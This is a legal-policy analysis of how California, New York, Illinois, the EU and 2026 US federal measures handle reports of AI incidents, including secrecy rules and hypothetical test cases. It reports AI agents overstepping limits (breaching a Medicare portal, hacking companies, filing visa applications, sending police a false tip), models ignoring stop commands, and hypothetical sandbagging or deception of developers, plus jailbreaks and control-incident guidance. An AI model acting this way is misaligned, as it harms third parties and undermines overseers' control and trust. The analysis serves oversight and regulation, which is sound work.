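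Suppose a safety engineer learns that a federal agency is running her company's model as an autonomous agent inside a foreign power grid. She thinks the agent could spread to hospitals and kill hundreds of people. If the operation is lawful, the danger does not count as a catastrophic risk, and the company may not have broken any rule by supplying the model. SB 53 would then not protect her if she told the Attorney General or a federal authority, because the same two grounds for protection apply to every recipient. California's general whistleblower law offers little help, since it mainly protects people who report violations of the law.

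She has a better case if she has good reason to think the operation is unlawful. The test is what she reasonably believes, so she might be protected even if a court later found that the agency had acted lawfully. But she will rarely have seen the agency's legal advice. A state law also cannot authorise her to give classified information to a state official.

Secrecy for employee reports has a different purpose, which is to protect a person who could lose their job. California's Attorney General keeps the identities of whistleblower hotline callers and their employers confidential during the initial review. From 2027, the Attorney General must also write an annual summary of employee reports, leaving out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. A company may have only a few dozen people in covered jobs, so even the subject of a complaint could reveal who made it. A blanket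 exemption is much easier to justify for employee reports than for the companies' own reports.

### The case for keeping every report secret

The most immediate reason for secrecy is that an incident may still be under way when the state receives the report, which New York and Illinois require within 72 hours. If thieves took a model's weights through a flaw in storage software that other laboratories also use, publishing the report in the first week could help others exploit the same flaw. This is a strong reason to withhold a report temporarily, but the exemptions are permanent.

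Dangerous details can stay dangerous for longer, since wording that gets past one model's safeguards may work on other models months later. Arnold and Llerena want much more reporting but accept that such information hazards are real. An official checking each report before release might not recognise the dangerous sentence, and nobody can withdraw a published document.

Secrecy may also make developers more candid. Since amending a report is optional, a company that expects its report to become public will probably write as little as it can and never amend it. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information currently attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less, and they want clear confidentiality rules alongside stricter reporting duties.

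Keeping incident reports from the public probably makes companies only modestly more candid. California exempts the reports from public disclosure, but the Office of Emergency Services can still send them to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer, and a company's lawyers are likely to fear the Attorney General more than a journalist.

### The case against

Under blanket secrecy, outsiders cannot check how well the state does its job. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage their risks and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. If an office never reads the reports, only its own staff will know. KQED contrasts SB 53 with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose that a breach occurred.

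Secrecy also prevents other people from learning from an incident. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors used the published facts to ask how hard the sandbox had been to escape, whether the test had rewarded the behaviour and whether there had been earlier warnings. Had OpenAI only filed a confidential report, few of these people would have known what to ask. Arnold and Llerena add that a state takes on the burden of reporting without most of the benefit if the information stays in an agency with limited authority.

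The reports have to contain very little, which both sides tend to overlook. A developer can give the required details without explaining how to make a nerve agent or break into a server, which weakens the argument that release would expose dangerous information. It also weakens the argument that release would spread useful lessons, because an engineer would learn little from so short a form. The public would mostly gain accountability, since people would know that an incident had happened, when it happened and which company had reported it. That seems valuable enough to make permanent secrecy for the whole form hard to justify, at least once the incident is over.

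### Two other ways to handle sensitive reports

A case-by-case exemption would make the office justify each refusal. California's Public Records Act already applies such a test to records that no specific exemption covers. The agency must show that, on the facts of the case, the public interest in withholding the record clearly outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Agencies must also release the harmless parts of a record if they can reasonably separate them from the rest.

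Under that test, the office could release the date of a theft of model weights and the developer's name while withholding the flaw the thieves used. SB 53 already relies on similar judgments when developers decide which passages of their frameworks are too dangerous to publish and when the office decides what to leave out of its annual summary.

The drawbacks are cost and uncertainty. The office would need staff who understand both AI and weapons, and requesters could sue over each refusal. With only a few reports a year, the cost should be manageable. But companies still could not know in advance what the office would release, which could make them less candid.

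Under the New York State Senate's *Cybersecurity incident reviews* (2025), a state commissioner reviews every report of a cybersecurity incident or ransom payment from municipalities and public authorities. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and so are the commissioner's assessments, recommendations and guidance, which makes this exemption broader than the one for AI incidents.

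But the commissioner may share information from the reports with bodies that face the same attacks, including signs of an intrusion and ways to defend against it. A town clerk in one county can therefore learn from a ransomware attack in another, even though newspapers cannot obtain the report. When a municipality asks for help, the commissioner must acknowledge the request within 48 hours and then provide advice.

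The AI laws have no equivalent channel. Their provisions for sharing reports cover only government bodies, so if one developer reports a way around its safeguards, they do not require the state to warn other developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a system closer to the cyber model, in which developers would disclose safety-critical information to the government and to one another, and independent experts in universities and civil society would receive the key points.

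That arrangement would be harder to run for AI developers than for municipalities, which don't compete with one another. A frontier developer could use a rival's incident report to learn about an unreleased model. The public also has a stronger claim to know about AI incidents because the developer may have caused them, while municipalities are usually the victims of the attacks they report.

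## How federal security reporting fits with the state laws

A state can keep an incident report from the public and still send it to the federal government. California, New York and Illinois let their officials share reports with federal agencies, but none requires it. California and New York also have provisions for developers that want a federal report to count as the state one.

### From a state office to a federal agency

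In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send an incident report to the federal government, the legislature, the governor or another state agency. New York's office may send one to any other governmental entity. The New York State Senate text suggests factors for officials to weigh, including the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need for agencies to coordinate. The office must consider telling the state's Attorney General, but it need not consider telling the FBI or any other federal body.

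Neither law sets a deadline for forwarding a report or specifies which federal agency should get it. If foreign spies stole a model's weights from a California lab and injured a guard, the state office could hold the report for weeks before deciding to send it to the FBI. The company would probably have called the FBI itself by then, so this gap may matter less than it seems.

Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" risks to national security when they pass a report on. New York's officials "may consider" such risks, so they can forward a report without considering them. Officials in California and Illinois can still send a report once they have considered the risks.

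The duty can also be a reason to send a report. If thieves get past a laboratory's defences, telling California's 120 legislators how they did it makes a leak more likely, but telling federal investigators might prevent another theft. Withholding the account from those investigators could be a greater risk to national security than sharing it with them.

State secrecy rules do not bind the federal agency that receives a report. New York exempts forwarded copies from disclosure, but only under its own public records law, and federal agencies are subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act. A journalist who could not get a report from New York State could ask the FBI for it, and the FBI would decide under the federal act. It might well refuse, because the act exempts classified information, confidential business information and some law enforcement records.

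### When a federal report can count as the state one

A designated federal standard is a federal law, rule or guidance document that a state accepts as a substitute for its own incident reporting duty. In New York, the document must meet two conditions:

- Its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

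It does not have to require any report to New York. California's conditions are nearly identical.

The state office first adopts a regulation that names the federal document. A developer that wants to rely on that document then declares its intent to the office. From then on, the developer satisfies the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard, until it withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the regulation. The office must revoke the regulation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

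The developer files one form by one deadline and no longer has to work out whether two sets of definitions cover the same event. But state law then requires it to meet the federal standard. If the federal deadline were 24 hours, a developer that reported on the third day would violate California's act, even though California's ordinary deadline is 15 days.

Because the state laws accept guidance documents, federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could become binding on a developer that chose to rely on it. A federal agency could then shape a state duty without making a rule of its own, and both the state and the developer would have agreed to this.

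New York requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities, but California does not. New York's office can therefore still review the report, forward it and count the incident in its annual summary, while California's office may not know about the incident.

In both states, a large developer that uses the federal route must still send the state its summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. In New York, the federal route replaces only the duty to report incidents. In California, it replaces duties in the act's reporting section, but the duty to send summaries is in a different section.

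No state appears to have designated a federal standard as of December 2026. New York's office gets the power to do so only on 1 January 2027, when its reporting section takes effect. States also have little to designate because, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (30 November 2026), no federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts.

### The federal measures of autumn 2026

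Without a federal rule, companies decided for themselves whom to tell and when. Fischer and Presta give two examples. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

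In late September, several AI companies signed a White House accord that committed them to safety controls and audits. President Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it.

The force's first case was the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic test model had filed. Anthropic discovered its models' misuse of government systems in late September and told the State Department about the applications on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). If the New York and Illinois laws covered events in which nobody was hurt, this delay of at least eight days would have exceeded the 72-hour limit they will apply.

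Anthropic disclosed another incident at about the same time, in which one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. The police criticised the delay, which they put at roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done, so a deadline that starts on discovery, as the states' deadlines do, would have shortened the delay only slightly.

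On 9 October, the force's leaders announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called the process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". They also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public. On public transparency, the federal demand goes further than the state laws, which give the public no right to see reports. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the federal demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

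The Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was assigned to build a reporting system for AI laboratories. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The White House said the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

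A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on handling incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, from limiting what agents can reach to notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It recommends that companies open a channel for reports from outsiders, who are sometimes the first to notice a stray agent.

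At a meeting on 12 November, the force discussed how to encourage companies to report without fear of legal consequences. On 7 December, the White House sent federal agencies a memo with the same aim.

### What companies must do and where the information goes

| Federal measure (2026) | Must companies comply? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force's demand, 9 October | The White House says so, but it named no law or penalty | Federal officials, affected organisations, the public |
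| Reporting system under Michael, begun 15 October | Not settled | Federal government |
| Guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, 16 October | No | The three agencies, affected organisations, the public |
| White House memo, 7 December | No, it instructs agencies | Government and other companies |

The 9 October demand is hard to classify. The statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, cites no statute, and they noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. But it mentions a memorandum of understanding with the laboratories and asks companies to honour "their obligations", so it may rest on the September accord. Trump has called that accord "morally binding", which implies that it isn't legally binding.

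A president can compel such reports if a statute authorizes it. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the October statement does not invoke that act.

A company that ignored the demand would still be taking a commercial and political risk, even if it broke no law. Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate the companies, and Michael's department buys their products.

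The October guidance is voluntary. In a press release of 20 October, the NSA (2026) did no more than "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt it. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models.

Federal law may soon require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) orders CISA to make a rule requiring these reports, but the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The duty to report would fall mainly on victims. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the company would report the intrusion but might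 not know which model was behind it.

It remains unclear what federal officials may do with the reports they receive. The October statement does not limit how they use the information or promise to share any of it with the states. Under Michael's system, a defence official could receive a report of an entirely civilian accident that no civil regulator hears about. The guidance at least includes two civilian agencies, NIST in the Department of Commerce and CISA in the Department of Homeland Security.

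### Whether the federal guidance could replace a state report

Of the documents published so far, the October guidance is the most likely to be designated a federal standard, because it is a guidance document and deals with incidents at AI developers. It centers on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. Actions directed by an attacker count as instructed. The guidance also covers near misses.

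| Critical safety incident under state law | Would it be a control incident? |
|---|---|
| Weight theft that injures someone | Only if an agent took the weights, or let them out, without instruction |
| Mass harm | Yes if an agent acted on its own; no if a user directed it to help with a weapon |
| Loss of control that injures someone | Usually yes, and also when nobody is injured |
| Deception of the developer | Usually yes, and also when catastrophic risk has not increased |

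The guidance is wider than the state laws in that it does not require deaths, injuries or damage, so it would cover the visa applications. But it is also narrower, because it leaves out human thieves and people who use an obedient model to do harm. Although a state office could call the guidance stricter because it covers so many harmless events, it would be odd to accept a standard that does not require a developer to report a mass poisoning that its chatbot helped a user plan.

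The agencies' descriptions of a control incident also differ. Under the guidance, an incident "may or may not affect an external party". The NSA's press release describes actions "with real-world impacts", which might exclude an agent that broke out of its test environment but never left the company's network. A state that wanted to designate the guidance would have to rely on its text, but a developer deciding what to report might reasonably be confused by the difference.

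The other federal measures fit less well. In its statement, the force demands immediate disclosure but does not define an incident, so an office could hardly compare the demand with the state's four categories. The CIRCIA rule covers attacks on infrastructure, not catastrophic risk from AI. Michael's system might meet the conditions, depending on whether it results in a written standard and which incidents that standard covers.

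### Relief from liability

In mid-October the administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, as Eastland (2026) described in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But by mid-November it was looking for ways to reduce the liability of companies that report.

Accounts of the November meeting differ on how far the task force went. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, officials urged agencies to explicitly limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer, for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a discussion about operators in banking, energy and emergency services, and says it produced no rule or new legal protection.

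The December memo is firmer, telling agencies to "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity incidents and to encourage voluntary sharing wherever the law allows, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Agencies have 12 months to do this and should propose ways to reduce the liability a report can create. Companies must still fix the weaknesses they report. The memo covers incidents that companies are not legally required to disclose, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026).

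If federal agencies promised not to use a candid report against the company that filed it, the company would have less reason to stay silent about an escape that hurt nobody. This could bring in reports of near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out.

The promise restrains only the federal agency's own enforcement and cannot stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. California sued OpenAI four days after the November meeting, and the memo would not end that case. The relief may also not cover the most serious incidents, because developers are legally required to report those to California, even if no federal law requires them to report them to the federal government.

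Another objection is that a company could use a voluntary report to protect itself from the consequences of its own carelessness. How serious this is depends on the terms each agency adopts. If regulators couldn't use the report as evidence, they would still be free to prove the same facts by other means, but exempting the company from any penalty for the incident would remove much of its reason to prevent the next one.

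Only Congress can give protection that binds everyone, and it has done so for a narrower kind of information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share signs of a cyber threat, or defences against one, with the government or each other. EconoTimes reports that the act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, it would fit some AI incidents poorly. It could cover a software flaw that let an agent escape, but probably not an account of how a model deceived its developer.

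### Federal preemption in December 2026

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute. Courts can also find a state law preempted because a company cannot obey both it and federal law, or because it obstructs what Congress set out to do.

The state reporting duties seem to be intact. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta described American reporting requirements as resting largely on state rules, and expected the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on schedule. None of the autumn's federal measures is a strong basis for preemption, because a statement, a voluntary guide and a memo to agencies are not statutes. A developer can follow all three and still file its report with California.

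The administration has opposed state AI laws more generally. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt them. An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

Supporters of a single national rule can reasonably argue that three states will soon require separate reports of the same event, and that the federal government is better placed to judge a threat to national security. But preempting the state duties before a federal duty exists would leave American developers with no general obligation to report. And if only federal agencies received the reports, they would be the only ones told about failures of the AI they use themselves.

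Michael told the November meeting about progress on national standards for AI developers, which would cover safety incident reporting. Their legal form will matter at least as much as their content. If the standards stay voluntary, California and New York can decide whether to designate them, and can withdraw the designation if the federal government weakens them. If Congress enacts the standards and bars states from requiring incident reports, the state duties end, and New York probably loses its right to copies.

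### A federal report in place of a Californian one

No federal standard is available yet, so this example uses a hypothetical one. Suppose a 2027 federal rule requires frontier developers to report all four kinds of critical safety incident to a federal office within 72 hours. California and New York both designate the rule, and a developer in San Jose declares to both states that it will rely on the rule.

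On Monday 4 October 2027, one of the developer's AI agents is running equipment in a chemical laboratory. It ignores a command to stop and releases chlorine, which injures two technicians. This is a critical safety incident because the developer has lost control of its model and people have been hurt. When the developer learns of it that morning, the leak is over and nobody is in further danger.

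The developer files its federal report on Thursday morning, within the 72-hour limit, and sends a copy to New York at the same time but nothing to California. Under California's ordinary rule, the Office of Emergency Services would have received a report by 19 October. The government as a whole therefore learns of the accident sooner, but the state where it happened may never learn of it.

California's office has no report to review or pass to the Attorney General. Its next annual summary, due on 1 January 2028, covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so the accident will not appear there. California employers must separately report serious injuries at work, so the state's workplace safety agency may learn about the chlorine, but it might not learn that a frontier model had ignored an order to stop.

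New York could fill the gap, because its office may send the report to other governmental entities, including California's. California's emergency office would then depend on a New York financial regulator to learn of an accident in San Jose.

If the developer instead files on Saturday, five days after the accident, it meets California's own deadline but misses the federal one, and so violates California's act. If it is a large developer, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The date on the report proves the violation, but California never received the report, so the Attorney General would have to get it from the company, the federal government or New York.

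If the laboratory was doing classified work for a federal agency, the full federal report might name the site and the chemical, and federal law would forbid the developer to send those details to New York. The developer could put them in a classified annex and send New York the rest. New York's law requires a copy of the report and makes no exception for an annex, but federal secrecy law would override it on that point. The problem would not come up in California, because the developer owed the state no report.

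## Weapons-relevant incidents tested against each law

None of the six incidents below, in its basic form, would require a developer to file a report with California, New York or Illinois. The EU's AI Office would learn of more of them, mainly because of the voluntary Code of Practice.

One case is a real military strike in 2026. The others are hypothetical and set in spring 2027, when all three state duties apply. Unless stated otherwise, the developer is a large frontier developer that sells its model in the EU and has signed the Code. The outcome is usually the same under all three state laws because they define key terms, including catastrophic risk, the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes for New York.

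The White House demand of 9 October 2026 is harder to apply because it does not define "incident". The answers below for this demand are therefore guesses at what officials would expect, assuming it still stands in 2027.

### A test finds that a model could help with a biological weapon

Developers have published similar findings. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later, in the system card describing ChatGPT agent's tests and safeguards, OpenAI said it was treating the product as highly capable in biology. It called this a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

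Under the state laws, a test result is not a critical safety incident, even if it leaves no doubt that a model can give expert-level help with weapons. Such help counts only once it has contributed to mass harm, and here the model helped only a tester. The developer might have to report the model, however, if it hid its ability, for example by deliberately answering badly because it recognised the test. The deception category excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this one was designed to measure knowledge of biology. A hidden ability of this kind also seems to be good evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

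The public may still learn of the finding from another document. When a large frontier developer deploys a new frontier model, California law requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it may do in a system card. The developer may redact the summary to protect public safety, but it must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so it probably could not say that the model posed no biological danger.

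If the company shelves the model, it publishes nothing. If it finds the ability in a model launched a year earlier, it can wait to publish until it deploys another model or a substantially modified version. The regular summaries large developers send to state officials cover only risks from internal use of their models, which may not include help for outsiders.

In the EU, signatories of the Code give the AI Office a Model Report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards, by the time they put the model on the market. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office would therefore receive far more information about the biology test than any American state would, including material that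 could be dangerous if it leaked.

A developer that discovers the ability after launch must update the Model Report if the finding materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for this. The developer must then give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update.

The federal demand probably does not cover a test in which the model only did what the tester asked. The federal guidance of October 2026 doesn't either, because a control incident requires an action that nobody told the model to take.

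### A user gets such help and the police arrest him before he acts

If a user gets past a chatbot's safeguards and obtains the same kind of help, but the police arrest him before he makes anything, the developer owes no report in any of the three states because no harm has followed. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that members of the public will also be able to report critical safety incidents in New York, but this event would not qualify as one even if a police officer reported it.

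Whether a developer must report an attack depends partly on the type of weapon. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that a man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, which caused several minor injuries. The weapons in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk do not include conventional explosives. A developer would not have to report a chatbot's help with such a bomb, even if hundreds of people died, unless the model had also escaped control or acted without human oversight.

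In the EU, the arrest is a near miss under the Code, so the developer files no incident report. However, it must update its Model Report if the near miss materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A working method for getting past the safeguards could well do that. If another user later succeeds with the same method and people die, the developer should include data on connected near misses in its final incident report. The AI Office might first learn of the arrest from that report.

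Federal officials would probably expect the developer to tell them immediately, since the reporting system that the Pentagon's Emil Michael is designing should cover jailbreaks. But the officials may already know about the case. If the FBI made the arrest, the developer may have learned of the case from a search warrant, and US courts can bar an online service from disclosing such a warrant. The developer might then have to update its Model Report without explaining why.

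The public would most likely learn of the case through the prosecution. Criminal charges and trials are normally public in the United States, although a court can seal documents that contain dangerous material.

### A foreign state steals a model's weights

The EU and the American states differ most when spies copy a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone. A signatory of the Code must report the theft to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Code covers access by any unauthorised actor, whether the thief works for a government or a criminal gang.

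The thief's identity matters more in judging how well the developer should have guarded the weights. The Code describes one kind of outside attacker in detail, a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Developers must also plan for other attackers they expect, which leaves them some discretion over whether to prepare for a foreign intelligence service.

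The duty is less certain for a developer that has not signed the Code. The Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding.

In the three states, a theft of model weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A duty to report could arise later if the thieves used their copy in an attack that injured someone, but the developer would have to recognise that its model had been used.

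California's mass harm category probably doesn't cover the theft of a frontier model's weights either. The weights may well be worth more than $1 billion, and the state's definition of property includes intangible property, but the category requires a frontier model to have done the damage, which rules out theft by human spies. The case for coverage is a little stronger if an unsupervised AI agent stole the weights, but the developer still has its own copy, so it probably hasn't lost any property. A fall in the company's share value does not count.

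Securities law may fill part of this gap. A company listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The US Attorney General can delay the disclosure for a limited period if disclosing the incident would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The rule already applies to Google's parent company, and it would apply to Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, once Anthropic is listed. Separately, defence contractors must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about cyber incidents that affect certain defence information, though the weights of a commercial model may not count as such information.

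The federal demand almost certainly covers the theft, because it applies to any incident involving a company's models and the task force that issued it presented disclosure as a matter of national security. People outside government would learn of the theft only if the company announced it, a securities filing mentioned it, prosecutors charged someone or the story leaked.

### An AI targeting system and the Minab school strike

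The US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, in the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The causes are still disputed. In press reports, US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had released no findings that confirmed or refuted this. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

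Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Nobody has publicly established that Claude contributed to the deaths.

California's reporting duty was already in force, and the number of deaths was well above its threshold of 50. Anthropic still appears to have owed no report, for two independent reasons. If the strike was lawful, it was lawful federal activity, so the risk does not count as catastrophic. If a human approved the target, the model was acting with meaningful human oversight.

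Both reasons are debatable. The Pentagon's findings might suggest that the strike was unlawful. SB 53 does not define "meaningful", and 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have worked in parallel, so the average alone doesn't prove that any of them rushed. But if an officer approved the school as a target without time to check it, a court could reasonably find that the oversight was not meaningful.

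Palantir would have to report an incident only if it had trained a frontier model itself, so the state laws don't cover failures in the rest of its software or in the military's data.

The EU AI Act does not cover Maven, because the US military was using it for defence and outside the EU. Claude is on general sale in the EU, so Anthropic has duties under Article 55. It is unsettled whether these duties apply to a military failure, and also unclear whether they extend to deaths in Iran. Article 55 has no geographical limit, but the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market.

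If the duty does apply, a signatory has ten days to report a death, starting when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. By Amodei's account, the ten days had not started in June. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in media reports, so a company cannot simply wait to be told. According to those reports, Claude is built into Maven, but that is not enough for a reasonable suspicion that its output led to this strike.

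The alleged cause also makes it unclear whether the Code's deadlines would apply. They depend on whether the model's involvement led to a death, directly or indirectly. If Claude accurately summarised a database whose entry for the school was out of date, the model worked as intended, but its summary could still meet that test. Anthropic could answer that the database was the real cause.

The public learned of the Minab strike from the press. The federal demand came after the strike, but its wording could cover a similar one, in which case the company would be reporting to the government that carried it out.

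### What the armed forces must report

The US armed forces have their own reporting rules. Under the Pentagon's law of war policy, military personnel and contractors who accompany the forces must report possible violations up the chain of command. A December 2023 instruction on civilian harm also required commands to assess reports that an operation had killed or injured civilians, whether or not anyone had broken the law.

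In 2017, Congress temporarily required the Pentagon to report each year on civilian casualties from its operations, with secret details in a classified annex. If the requirement still applies, the report on 2026 should cover Minab.

The Pentagon uses a separate system for accidents outside combat, such as a drone that crashes into a barracks during training. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak openly, and the armed forces keep those statements out of disciplinary cases. If the accident is serious, a separate legal investigation can produce a report for public release.

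Under these rules, commanders, and sometimes Congress and the public, can learn that people died, but the Pentagon does not have to tell a civil AI regulator that a model contributed. Unless someone asks about the software, an investigator may also record an AI failure as an intelligence failure, because the officer would have received the faulty output as intelligence.

### A classified deployment exposes a fault in the civilian product

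Suppose a developer runs its model for an American intelligence agency on a classified network, and the operators notice that the model sometimes keeps working after they tell it to stop. The version that hospitals use has the same fault, which has not yet hurt anyone.

None of the state laws requires a report. If the fault injured a technician at the agency, it would count as a loss of control of the model, and the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, leaving out anything classified. The developer would have 15 days to report it to California, unless its contract with the agency forbade disclosure.

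The AI Office might learn of the fault from an updated Model Report. But signatories may redact a Model Report where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it, and for an American company those include American laws. The update could therefore reach the AI Office without a description of the fault.

The Code allows redactions in incident reports only as far as other EU law requires. So if the fault later killed a patient in Lyon, American secrecy law would not justify gaps in the report under the Code, but an employee who filled those gaps might face prosecution in the United States. The developer would presumably report the death and leave out what it had learned at the agency.

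If the hospital product is a high-risk AI system, Article 20 of the AI Act requires action even if no one has been injured. A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct it and inform its customers. If the system endangers health or safety, the provider must also tell the market surveillance authority. Article 20 is postponed, along with the other rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the earliest.

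If the agency's own staff find the fault, the developer may never hear of it. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a company about a flaw in its software or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. It is unclear whether that process covers a model that ignores commands.

If the developer's security-cleared employees find the fault, they may be unable to tell colleagues without clearance how they found it. They could try to reproduce the fault on an unclassified system and pass the unclassified version to the product team. The hospitals would then get a corrected model, but nobody outside the company would know why it had been changed.

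The federal demand might not cover a fault that has not yet caused an incident. The voluntary October guidance does. As Hoefer explains, a control near miss under the guidance is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Reporting under the guidance suits this case better than reporting to a state office, because the National Security Agency, one of the agencies receiving the reports, routinely handles classified material. The public would be unlikely to learn of the fault by any route.

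### Drone software injures a bystander in civilian use

The Toulouse company from the earlier examples sells its drone software to the army and to civilian customers. Suppose a forestry firm is using the software to survey trees when it fails to recognise a walker, and the drone hits her and breaks her arm. The military exclusion does not apply because the flight was civilian.

The company probably still does not have to report the accident under Article 73. Surveying trees is not among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and the Act leaves AI used as a safety component of a drone largely to aviation law. Under the EU's aviation rules, the forestry firm must report a serious injury to the national aviation authority within 72 hours. The authority may learn that a drone hit a walker but not that the software failed to detect her.

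If the border police had been flying the drone, the software would probably be high-risk. The company would then have 15 days to tell the data protection authority about serious harm to a person's health (Article 73, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A broken arm would probably qualify, and a bruise would not, but DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticised the definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The reporting duty will not apply until December 2027.

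In the United States, a company that makes drone software is unlikely to be a frontier developer. If it had built the software on another company's frontier model, the model's developer would have to report the incident only if it had lost control of the model. None of the state laws defines loss of control, but a drone that followed its route and failed to detect a person seems to have made a mistake while following its instructions. Federal aviation rules are more useful here because they require the pilot of a small commercial drone to report a serious injury to the Federal Aviation Administration within ten days.

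It is unclear whether the federal AI demand applies. Curi and colleagues report that it covers all AI companies, but the task force's statement refers to "frontier SI labs" (SI means super intelligence), and a drone company could reasonably conclude that it is not one. The public has a fair chance of learning about this accident because the walker can talk to a newspaper and journalists can request aviation records.

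### Why the reports are missing

Most of the gaps come from the laws' high harm thresholds, not from national security clauses. The states would receive no report about the biology test, the arrest, the stolen weights or the classified fault because no harm has occurred yet. The same thresholds kept the Hugging Face breach out of California's system, and Fischer and Presta found that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met them.

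The targeting case is the only one in which an excluded purpose matters. The EU excludes it through a national security clause, and the states through an exclusion for lawful federal activity. Removing these provisions might still not lead to a report. Without its military exclusion, the AI Act would cover targeting systems used in the EU, but Article 73 would still not apply because Annex III does not list military targeting as a high-risk use. In California, a human's approval of the target would still be an obstacle to reporting.

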